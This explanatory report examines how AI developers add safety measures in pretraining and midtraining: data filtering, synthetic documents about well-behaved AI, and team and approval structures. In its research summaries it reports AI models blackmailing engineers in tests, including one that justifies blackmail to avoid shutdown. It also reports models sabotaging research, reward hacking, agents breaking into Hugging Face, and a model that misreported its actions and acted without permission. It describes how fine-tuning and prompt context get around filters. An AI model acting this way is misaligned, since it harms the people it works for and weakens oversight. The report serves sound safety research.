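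The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps (updates to the parameters) on about 300 million tokens of papers that the filter was meant to catch. The models regained some of it but still had less than the unfiltered baseline. Earlier safeguards, which developers add in post-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The strongest alternative that the team tried, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

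An attacker could afford 10,000 steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost under $100 at the same price. Good data is harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack both the dangerous documents and the expertise to write them.

Filtering gives little protection against people who already have the documents. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the baseline. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

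A model may also infer what the filter removed. Li and colleagues showed this in a fictional world of drugs and side effects. They deleted every sentence that explained how to cause a harmful outcome, but kept sentences such as "drug B leads to heart failure". A small model trained on the rest could still name a drug that would cause heart failure. When the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, it gave the harmful information 31% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43% of the time.

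By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become more cautious about filtering. He was concerned that companies were treating it as a complete solution and that his paper had made it look better than it was. He thought he should have put more weight on its failure to protect downloadable models, since attackers can retrain them or supply the information in the prompt. In 2025 he had played down this problem because models then seemed to add little for someone who already had the documents and a search engine. He changed his mind after AI agents made him far more productive at writing code, which he already knew how to do.

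His caution applies to models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model private has other ways to cover the gaps that filtering leaves. O'Brien and colleagues saw one of those gaps as useful, because a company could leave sensitive biology out of the model and let trusted scientists supply it through a database.

They also proposed that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. For tendencies, adding text may work better than removing it.

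### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues tested both approaches on the same tendency. The table shows how often each of the four models they compared, before post-training, chose the harmful action in a questionnaire about AI systems facing difficult decisions. The researchers based most of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the rest on textbooks.

| Change to the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
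|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The researchers think this is because the added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the filtered model's training data contains almost nothing about such situations. A model trained with both changes did about as well as the one that only had good examples added.

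The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence than the fall from 45% to 9% on the questions based on articles, because the researchers wrote none of the added documents for the textbook questions. They wrote thousands for each question based on an article, so the training data resembled that part of the test and the model may have just learned the answers. But the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both groups of questions, so they may share a style that a model can recognise.

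The difference remained after post-training. All four models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the researchers then prompted them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

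This comparison puts post-training at a slight disadvantage. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the questionnaire is about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A developer that cared about those behaviours would train against them directly, as Anthropic did when it used a small set of conversations to remove agentic misalignment in its own tests. The study shows that good pretraining data helps when post-training targets other behaviours, but not how much it would add if post-training targeted the same ones.

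Scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on when the documents entered training. For the model trained on good examples throughout, the score on following instructions stayed at 62%, but scores on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense each fell by 11 points. The researchers point out that other people had tuned the original data to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition would lower the scores. They could not afford to train each model more than once, so some of the loss may be chance, but a pretraining lead would still notice an 11-point drop.

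The researchers list other limits. The models chose between two written options and never had to act on their choice. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing unsafe code, starts to misbehave more generally.

### Employers and selective publication

Five of the eight studies have no author from a company that builds leading models. The other three have authors from Anthropic, but only one was done entirely by Anthropic. Across all eight studies, about a quarter of the roughly 50 authors had a link to Anthropic, even counting everyone who signed that study. None of the authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI as an employer.

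This is roughly what we would expect if the separation of teams kept company safety staff out of pretraining. Among the outsiders, O'Brien and colleagues relied on donated processors to develop their filter, and Tice and colleagues relied on computing time on a British supercomputer and from two other donors. Both groups trained models far behind the best commercial ones.

Working for a developer doesn't guarantee access to its pretraining system either. Rathi listed both Anthropic and Stanford as employers, yet Rathi and Radford write that they lacked the resources to train models big enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as their test subject instead. Their largest models ran on eight processors. This is what one would expect if a safety project at a developer had no access to the main pretraining system, though they may have preferred a small project that they could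 publish in full, including the code.

EleutherAI has a different explanation of why so few people had studied filtering as a way to prevent dangerous abilities. Universities and non-profits found pretraining too expensive. Companies had the money and skill, but avoided revealing details of their data because competitors could use the information and copyright holders could sue. This explanation implies that companies have done research that outsiders don't see.

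Suppose, for example, that developers had run 15 studies of safety methods in pretraining and published three, while outsiders had run five and published them all. The public record would contain three company studies and five others, exactly as it would if developers had run only three studies and published every one. The separation of teams could explain the second case but not the first, and readers can't tell from author lists which case they are looking at.

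Some work appears to be unpublished. Rathi and Radford state that most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, and note that no developer explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Each company presumably did judge the result internally. The public record contains detailed studies of small models that are not sold, but only a few sentences about the filters in models that millions of people use.

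According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI recently revealed that it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it plans to release for anyone to download. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the numbers. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the material came from midtraining data and reinforcement-learning tasks, so removing it may not have required any change to the main pretraining data. Moonshot hasn't said which team proposed the removal.

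All these commercial examples remove or mark text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked best for Tice and colleagues, but there is no public evidence that a developer has done this in a main pretraining run. Filters have an advantage inside a company because staff have already built tools to remove sexual or hateful text from earlier models' training data, and because legal and public pressure favours filtering. A new dataset about AI behaviour lacks this support, so someone in charge of the data mixture has to want it. The separation of teams may therefore matter more for adding text than for removing it, though adding text is also a much newer method.

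Lack of awareness of the research probably isn't why developers hold back. Zico Kolter, a co-author of both Carnegie Mellon papers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI later hired Korbak. His interests had already widened at the UK AI Security Institute, where he worked on how to control a model that might be misaligned, so it would be wrong to conclude that joining a company took him away from pretraining.

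Anthropic's own study is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the claim, that the division stops safety researchers from trying methods in pretraining. Anthropic's safety researchers chose a pretraining method, used the company's data and trained several pairs of models. But this is one study at a fairly unusual company, whose head of pretraining had earlier worked on OpenAI's safety team and could call on Perez for help. The researchers also needed the pretraining system only for experiments. Anthropic has published nothing on whether they could have put their filter into the next Claude model.

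By contrast, Radford was first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which helped establish large-scale pretraining, and he published research on a pretraining safety method after leaving the company. He may have had no time for such research at OpenAI, become interested in it later, or done similar work there that OpenAI kept private.

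## Synthetic documents added after the main pretraining run

After the main pretraining run, Anthropic trains the base model on synthetic documents that resemble pretraining text. This is similar to adding text about well-behaved AI to the main run, which no developer has publicly reported doing. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have tested versions of Anthropic's method on their own models, with mixed results.

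### How the method works

The developer starts with a written description of the behaviour it wants. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company expects Claude to think, behave and choose between conflicting goals. An AI model then writes documents that might exist in a world where AI systems behaved that way.

Generating varied synthetic documents without losing quality is difficult. In the procedure Anthropic describes, Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It then writes several documents for each subtype, and a new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each one.

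Anthropic's instructions forbid invented facts about the constitution or the wider world. Some documents should criticise the constitution, so that the collection reads like real public discussion. But any quotes from Claude have to agree with the constitution, because a model might copy bad behaviour it reads about. Claude also has to avoid a list of names it would otherwise repeat, including Chen and Johnson.

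Some of the documents are fiction. Anthropic wanted the narration in one set of about 12,000 stories to show both what a character does and why it acts well. In many of them, the character sets boundaries or stays calm during an ordinary difficult conversation.

The base model then trains on the documents by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining, with no user questions or assistant replies. Researchers often mix in an equal amount of ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning on chats comes next, followed by reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a small version of this sequence. In that version, an AI judge checked each answer against a constitution during reinforcement learning, and the training also included maths and coding problems.

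Anthropic compared training on documents with training on chats. It converted each set of documents into questions and answers and trained separate models on the converted versions. The models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better. Anthropic's explanation is that a base model is used to learning facts from documents, but if it sees an assistant stating unfamiliar facts in a chat, it may learn that the assistant makes things up.

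The method needs little text compared with pretraining. Anthropic's largest collections held 300 to 350 million tokens, while 1% of the pretraining text for the largest K2-Horizon model would be more than 400 times as much. At the rate Tice and colleagues paid to train their 6.9-billion-parameter models, training on 300 million tokens would take about 11 H100-hours and cost about $22. Claude is presumably far larger, and writing the documents probably costs more than training on them, but a research team could still afford many attempts.

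### What Anthropic found

Anthropic developed the method partly in response to agentic misalignment. It reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time in the blackmail test.

The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to the tests, in which it could have done something unethical but didn't. This helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which Claude also reasoned about its values and ethics worked much better. To produce these, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training.

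The best dataset was the small set of advice chats, which looked least like the tests. In these chats, the user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
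|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Claude resists and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who has a dilemma | 3 million | 0 to 1% |

The last row is a range because Anthropic reports zero in its summary, while a later comparison implies about 1%. In that comparison, the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrites its advice to fit the constitution better. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answers.

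The advice dataset also generalised best. Models trained on it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many situations besides these three. The other approach, training on situations like the tests, can generalise poorly. Anthropic used it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

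In separate experiments, Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories and documents about the constitution, then on ordinary chats. Adding the stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These experiments started from a much higher rate and used a different test, so they can't show whether documents work better than advice. Anthropic uses both and says their benefits add up.

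The company thinks the documents work by changing how the base model predicts an AI will behave. A base model is trained on many stories in which an AI turns on people, and an unfamiliar dramatic situation may prompt it to continue such a story. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, meaning that it never blackmails anyone in the test. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in released models came from the documents. Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had trained on situations resembling the test. Anthropic didn't apply the new methods to a commercial model until Opus 4.5, when it also improved its reinforcement learning.

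### Google DeepMind's experiment on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team adapted this method for Gemini 3 Flash. The company's informal research post, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes two stages. The team first trained the model on invented Reddit threads, emails, blog posts and research papers that described Gemini as having certain good traits. It then fine-tuned the model on chats in which Gemini showed those traits without mentioning them.

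The training chats were single exchanges about difficult decisions, so the team chose four tests that looked different:

- whether Gemini, acting as a therapist, would agree with a client's delusions over a long conversation
- whether it would break rules to reach a target while using tools
- whether it would do something like leak information when its own autonomy was under threat
- whether another AI could get it to violate a particular trait within five turns

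The chats improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. Scores on the team's capability tests barely changed. These results fit Google DeepMind's earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning has a large effect on Gemini's safety behaviour.

The team found the document stage much harder to get right. It spent many weeks of staff time without a positive result, and the model often lost a lot of ability. Starting from a model that had only been through pretraining seemed to help, because it had no chat skills for the documents to erase. The early versions also learned to recite the traits well before they acted on them.

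When the team used chats to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the model began asking all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but together they taught the model to always ask. The team wrote a program to find such patterns before training. The team also found that many of its documents told the same story, in which someone is annoyed with Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right.

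Anthropic and Google agree that a modest set of good chats is effective and that documents can add to its effect. The Google team's failures suggest that published successes make the document stage look easier than it is.

### Does it matter when the documents are added?

Tice and colleagues tested how late a developer can add synthetic documents. Besides the model trained with the documents throughout, they trained one with them only in midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. For another, they added the documents only after midtraining, in a further billion tokens that were half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining.

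| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | H100-hours needed to repeat the experiment | Average score on seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | 49% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 20,000 | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | about 1,800 (estimate) | 47% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | about 36 (estimate) | 47% |

If every token costs the same to process, trying a new set of documents after midtraining costs an estimated $73, compared with $40,000 for a new model.

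Adding the documents late gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. Before post-training, late addition changed the model's answers even more. After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them after midtraining. With only one run of each model, this difference could easily be chance.

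This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount of text determines how strongly a model holds a behaviour, since the late models were trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The researchers have no clear explanation. Perhaps a base model gives extra weight to its most recent training data, in which case later training might displace the effect just as easily.

The loss in ability also depended on the timing. The two late models lost 2 points instead of 11 on the easy science test, but 6 instead of 2 on MMLU. A data team that watches MMLU might not accept that loss, but it could ask for another attempt without waiting for the next main run.

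### Pretraining, midtraining or post-training

Researchers use different names for this method. Tice and colleagues call all their versions "alignment pretraining", because they use "pretraining data" to mean any unstructured text that a model sees before post-training. OpenAI's researchers call it "alignment midtraining". Anthropic prefers "synthetic document fine-tuning", and Google's post uses "finetuning" in its title and "midtraining" for the same stage in its text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used synthetic documents to teach compassion for sentient beings, treats midtraining as similar to both continued pretraining and document fine-tuning.

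Training on synthetic documents after the main run could be called pretraining, since the model learns in the same way and from the same kind of text. The objection to that label is that the developer hasn't changed what the model read during the main run, so any harmful expectations it picked up there are still present. The method fits the usual meaning of midtraining if the developer applies it to a base model, and of post-training if the model has already learned to chat.

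If Anthropic's method counts as alignment pretraining, at least one large company has adopted alignment pretraining for its commercial models. If it counts as midtraining, there is still no public example of a company adding such text to a main run. Midtraining is the more useful description here, because a safety researcher would most clearly need the data team's agreement to add text to a main run.

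### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Anthropic tested whether later training undid the benefits of the synthetic documents. It prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The versions that were more aligned beforehand remained more aligned afterward.

But Anthropic used only training tasks that target harmlessness, which encourage the same behavior as the documents. Most concern is about reinforcement learning for capability, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, a model justifies blackmail by arguing that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing the goal it was given. Rewarding a model for reaching its goals could strengthen such reasoning. Anthropic does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack, or get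 a high score without really doing the task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the method with capability training. Korbak and eight colleagues trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of the good examples that Tice and colleagues had released. A second copy got the bad examples, and a third got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

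On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In realistic tests the effect mostly disappeared. The models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly on most chat tests, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The model trained on good examples did better when tested for blackmail. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average scores.

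The two companies' results are compatible. Anthropic's documents described its constitution in detail, and its later training taught the same values. OpenAI trained its model on fictional scenarios and then gave it no further training in good behaviour. Synthetic documents may help mainly when later training reinforces them, which would make them a supplement to safety training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. After identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, the first copy favoured cheaper items in other fields, such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political views. Such documents can therefore determine what a model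 learns from ambiguous examples.

The same researchers then reduced agentic misalignment in a larger open model from 68% to 5% by training it on both documents and chats. Neither achieved this alone. However, with much more fine-tuning data, a second model trained on chats that included written-out reasoning did about as well without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues therefore think the method might add little at companies that do extensive reasoning training.

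*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is easy to undo. The researchers invented a trading world in which a model assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit, that fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

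Their reinforcement learning experiments, on a smaller model, were also discouraging. When they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and the model answered without reasoning first, the advantage from the documents shrank from 34% to 8%. When the model reasoned first, the advantage fell only slightly, but the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers ran most of these experiments only once, in a fictional setting, and they expect that companies have better methods.

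In the clearest failure, Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) wrote documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They hoped that a model that believed this would not see itself as a bad actor when it learned to cheat. After 200 million tokens, the model did describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But when the researchers taught it to cheat on coding problems, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't read the documents. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the problem.

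Jose and Stastny think synthetic documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one. In a control experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. The link between cheating and bad character probably comes from pretraining, so changing the main mixture might weaken it, though Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples throughout pretraining didn't prevent emergent misalignment either.

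### Convenience and technical merit

The method lets a safety team influence what a base model is trained on without a new main pretraining run. The safety team may also not need the data team's approval, since it can work on a copy of the finished base model. *Teaching Claude why* has eleven authors, including Jan Leike, and does not mention a change to the pretraining mixture. If the separation of teams makes that mixture hard to change, we would expect safety researchers to develop a method like this.

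The best evidence that ease of adoption affects when researchers intervene in training comes from OpenAI. Korbak and his colleagues write that they focused on midtraining because it is "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". Korbak had changed the text throughout pretraining when he worked at a university, but at OpenAI he started from a model that had already been pretrained.

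However, the lower risk of adding documents after the main run is also a technical advantage. A failed document stage wastes hours or days of computing, while a failed main run can waste weeks, whichever team is responsible. Korbak's earlier model had only 124 million parameters, so repeating that experiment at the size of o4-mini would have been far more expensive. Anthropic had a further reason to add documents late, because it noticed agentic misalignment while testing Claude 4, after pretraining was over. A company that finds a fault in a finished base model has to fix it in that model or wait for the next one.

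Tice and colleagues controlled every stage of training and needed no one's permission to change the data mixture, but they still recommended adding synthetic documents late in training as the efficient choice. Their preference can't have come from a division between teams, so Anthropic's researchers might well have made the same choice if they had controlled the pretraining data.

Adding documents late in training still requires approval. The same team assembled the pretraining and midtraining mixtures for Olmo 3, and a single data team may control both at other developers. Adding the documents in a separate stage after midtraining would avoid needing that team's approval, but it would affect everyone who works on the model afterwards. They would have good reason to object if it caused the capability losses that the Google team saw. Anthropic has used its methods on every commercial model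 since Opus 4.5, so someone there must have agreed to the change, but the company hasn't said who.

Separating the teams may have a greater effect on which experiments are never run. OpenAI's researchers suspect that changes made earlier in training could survive reinforcement learning better. To test this, a developer would have to pretrain two fairly large models, one with the documents included throughout and one with them added at the end, and then give both the same reasoning training. Tice and colleagues compared the two methods in small models but did not test reinforcement learning. A safety team that controls only the later stages can't run the full experiment at a commercial scale without the pretraining team's help, and no developer has published one.

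## Ways to give safety staff a say over pretraining

To give safety staff more influence over pretraining data, a developer could create a safety team that specialises in pretraining, require senior staff to approve each training run, make one team responsible for both capability and safety, or adopt filters and data that an outside institute has tested. Developers have tried parts of all four, mostly since 2025, but have published very little about the results.

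| Arrangement | Who proposes a change | Who decides | What developers have tried | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team for pretraining | The specialist team | Probably the pretraining or training leads | A team at OpenAI | Good research never enters a main run |
| Formal approval | The training team, which submits evidence | Senior reviewers or a regulator | A procedure for reinforcement learning at OpenAI; a delay to pretraining at Anthropic | Reviewers judge the run and ignore the text |
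| One team for both | Anyone on the team | The team's leader | Small open developers; Safe Superintelligence's stated aim | Nobody outside the team objects when capability wins |
| Outside institute | The institute | The developer | OpenAI's test of outside researchers' documents | The filter or data doesn't suit the developer's own mixture |

### A safety team that specialises in pretraining

On 30 October 2025, OpenAI advertised a job on its Pretraining Safety team, which is part of Safety Systems, not the training organisation. The team aims to make base models safer and more capable.

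Much of the job is measurement. The researcher would track when unsafe behaviour first appears in a base model, and learn to predict it from early-stage models so that OpenAI can reduce risk "without waiting for full-scale training runs". Researchers could measure the probability a small model assigns to a harmful answer, much as the Olmo 3 team did with correct answers. If pretraining staff saw that number next to their benchmark scores, they could consider it when comparing data mixtures.

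The researcher's work on data selection would overlap with that of OpenAI's Data Understanding team, which selects pretraining data to improve capabilities. Outsiders don't know how the two teams settle disagreements.

Another task is to add safety-oriented loss functions to the pretraining system. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training. Ordinary pretraining counts every token equally, but a developer can give each token a weight:

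loss = w₁ × (−log₂ p₁) + w₂ × (−log₂ p₂) + w₃ × (−log₂ p₃) + …

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *w* is the weight. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. If the third token is part of a recipe for a toxin and the developer sets its weight to zero, the total falls to 3, and learning to predict that token no longer lowers the loss. Rathi and Radford used this as one of their two methods of filtering medical tokens.

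The team is also responsible for network designs that make a model's capabilities easier to control. Alex Cloud and colleagues described one such method, gradient routing, in 2024. Developers mark certain text and let only a chosen part of the network change while the model trains on it. Much of the knowledge in that text then collects in that part, which the developers can delete.

A new dataset can go through the existing pretraining system, but a new loss function or network design changes code that the whole run depends on. A researcher working on either might get further inside the Training team than in Safety Systems. But managers in Safety Systems presumably judge the team by its effect on risk, so it can keep working on a method that pretraining staff would drop after one bad benchmark score.

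The team has no published power to approve its own proposals, so it probably has to persuade colleagues, as the responsible-AI staff in the interview studies did. No known published research carries the team's name. The closest is OpenAI's March 2026 test of adding synthetic documents after pretraining, but it is unclear whether the team took part. By August 2026 OpenAI had stopped accepting applications for the job, which could mean it had filled the post or dropped it. No public source confirms that the team still existed after OpenAI reorganised its safety leadership in July 2026.

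### Approval before a training run

A formal approval step would let safety staff block a run by withholding their agreement, which a specialist team can't do. OpenAI has proposed such a step for reinforcement learning, based on safety cases, which are used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

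OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. The documentation covers alignment training, the sealed environments in which the model works, and live monitoring. Someone else then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run.

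The head of safety would therefore have a veto, not just the advisory role that Rohin Shah described at Google DeepMind. The senior leader in charge of a run would also answer for the safety case and any incident, and OpenAI would count this in performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it announced them, so nobody outside knows how the reviewers use their vetoes.

But the proposal doesn't cover pretraining. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. The training data they require staff to review consists of the tasks a model practises on and the programs that grade its work, which it can learn to cheat.

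Safety cases can also cover pretraining. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts designing and training a system as part of development, and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. Evidence is harder to get before pretraining because there is no model to test yet, so reviewers would have to rely on trial runs and on what happened with earlier models.

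OpenAI also had an urgent reason to start with reinforcement learning. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A base model that only completes text couldn't have done that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for biological threats used less than 1% of the computation needed to train their model. The two percentages measure different things, but a company with enough computing power for such monitoring probably has enough for such a filter.

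As far as is publicly known, OpenAI also left pretraining unchanged in its response to a later failure. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about its own actions than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning. That may be the right remedy, since Astra behaved worse than an earlier model in the same series. It is also much cheaper than pretraining a new base model.

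In November OpenAI described reviews covering the whole path to release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. Pretraining happens during the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage comes long after the company has settled the data mixture. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes a similar order at Google DeepMind, where company councils approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold.

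Anthropic has applied a safety condition to pretraining. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised the alignment and security standard it must meet before training its next generation of models. It had delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

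Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was improving its pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and assessing the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. This is the strongest public evidence that a large developer is changing its main pretraining data to improve alignment. It isn't known whether Anthropic was adding text, removing it or both, or which team chose the changes.

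Outsiders can't easily check what the delay involved. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another thought that someone inside the company would expose the claim if it were false.

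Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and letting regulators block the training. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, this would cover pretraining. The same blogger, thezvi, supports the requirement in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that anyone could write it in a way that stops unwilling companies from gaming it. He thinks Anthropic has already shown the problem by writing one framework to satisfy a California law but following a separate policy in practice.

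Even a real veto is poorly suited to adjusting a data mixture. Stopping a run can cause weeks of delay, so a head of safety would probably save the veto for serious problems, and few would use it just to add 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. A company could instead leave the data team in control but require it to list the safety changes it tested and explain to someone who could challenge its reasons why it left any out.

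### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

In July 2025, the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI (2026) has since published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Code. The framework mainly covers released models, but also some internal uses.

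The chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to use appropriate safety measures. Its first example is filtering and cleaning training data, including data that might give a model undesirable tendencies. That wording is broad enough to cover stories about malicious AI as well as weapons information. But a company can comply by using other measures on the list, such as training the model to refuse requests or filtering its outputs. Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to run lighter tests at points they choose during development.

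The Code's rules on responsibility matter more for the separation of teams. Executives who run the relevant work, such as a head of research, own the risks it creates, and managers under them own the risks in their own areas. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but must not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees the whole system, and someone such as an internal auditor checks that it works.

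Applied to pretraining, these rules would make the head of research responsible for what the data does to the model, and leave safety staff to check. Giving this duty to the people who already control the data may change their behaviour more than an occasional veto would. However, the Code has no rule on who approves a data mixture, so a company could name its head of research as the owner of every risk without changing what the data team does.

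The rule on monitoring may also be awkward for OpenAI, which made Mia Glaese vice president of research and safety in July 2026. If her job includes running the development of new models, someone else must be the executive who monitors the risks.

### One team for capability and safety

Small open developers often have little separation between pretraining and safety work. Someone on the Olmo 3 team who wanted a safety change could presumably propose it the same way as a change to the maths data.

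Yet that team's published comparisons of base models include no safety test. Tice and colleagues, who also controlled every stage, did test safety, because that was the purpose of their project. A team's goals seem to matter more than whether everyone belongs to it. A large company that merged its teams might therefore keep choosing data to improve its benchmark scores, with fewer people in a position to object.

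Safe Superintelligence is the best-known company built around integrating safety and capabilities work. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced that they would work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure wouldn't interfere.

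The company has disclosed almost nothing about its methods, so it offers no evidence about whether this works. The founders' announcement also did not explain who would slow the capabilities work down if safety fell behind, or how they would measure which was ahead.

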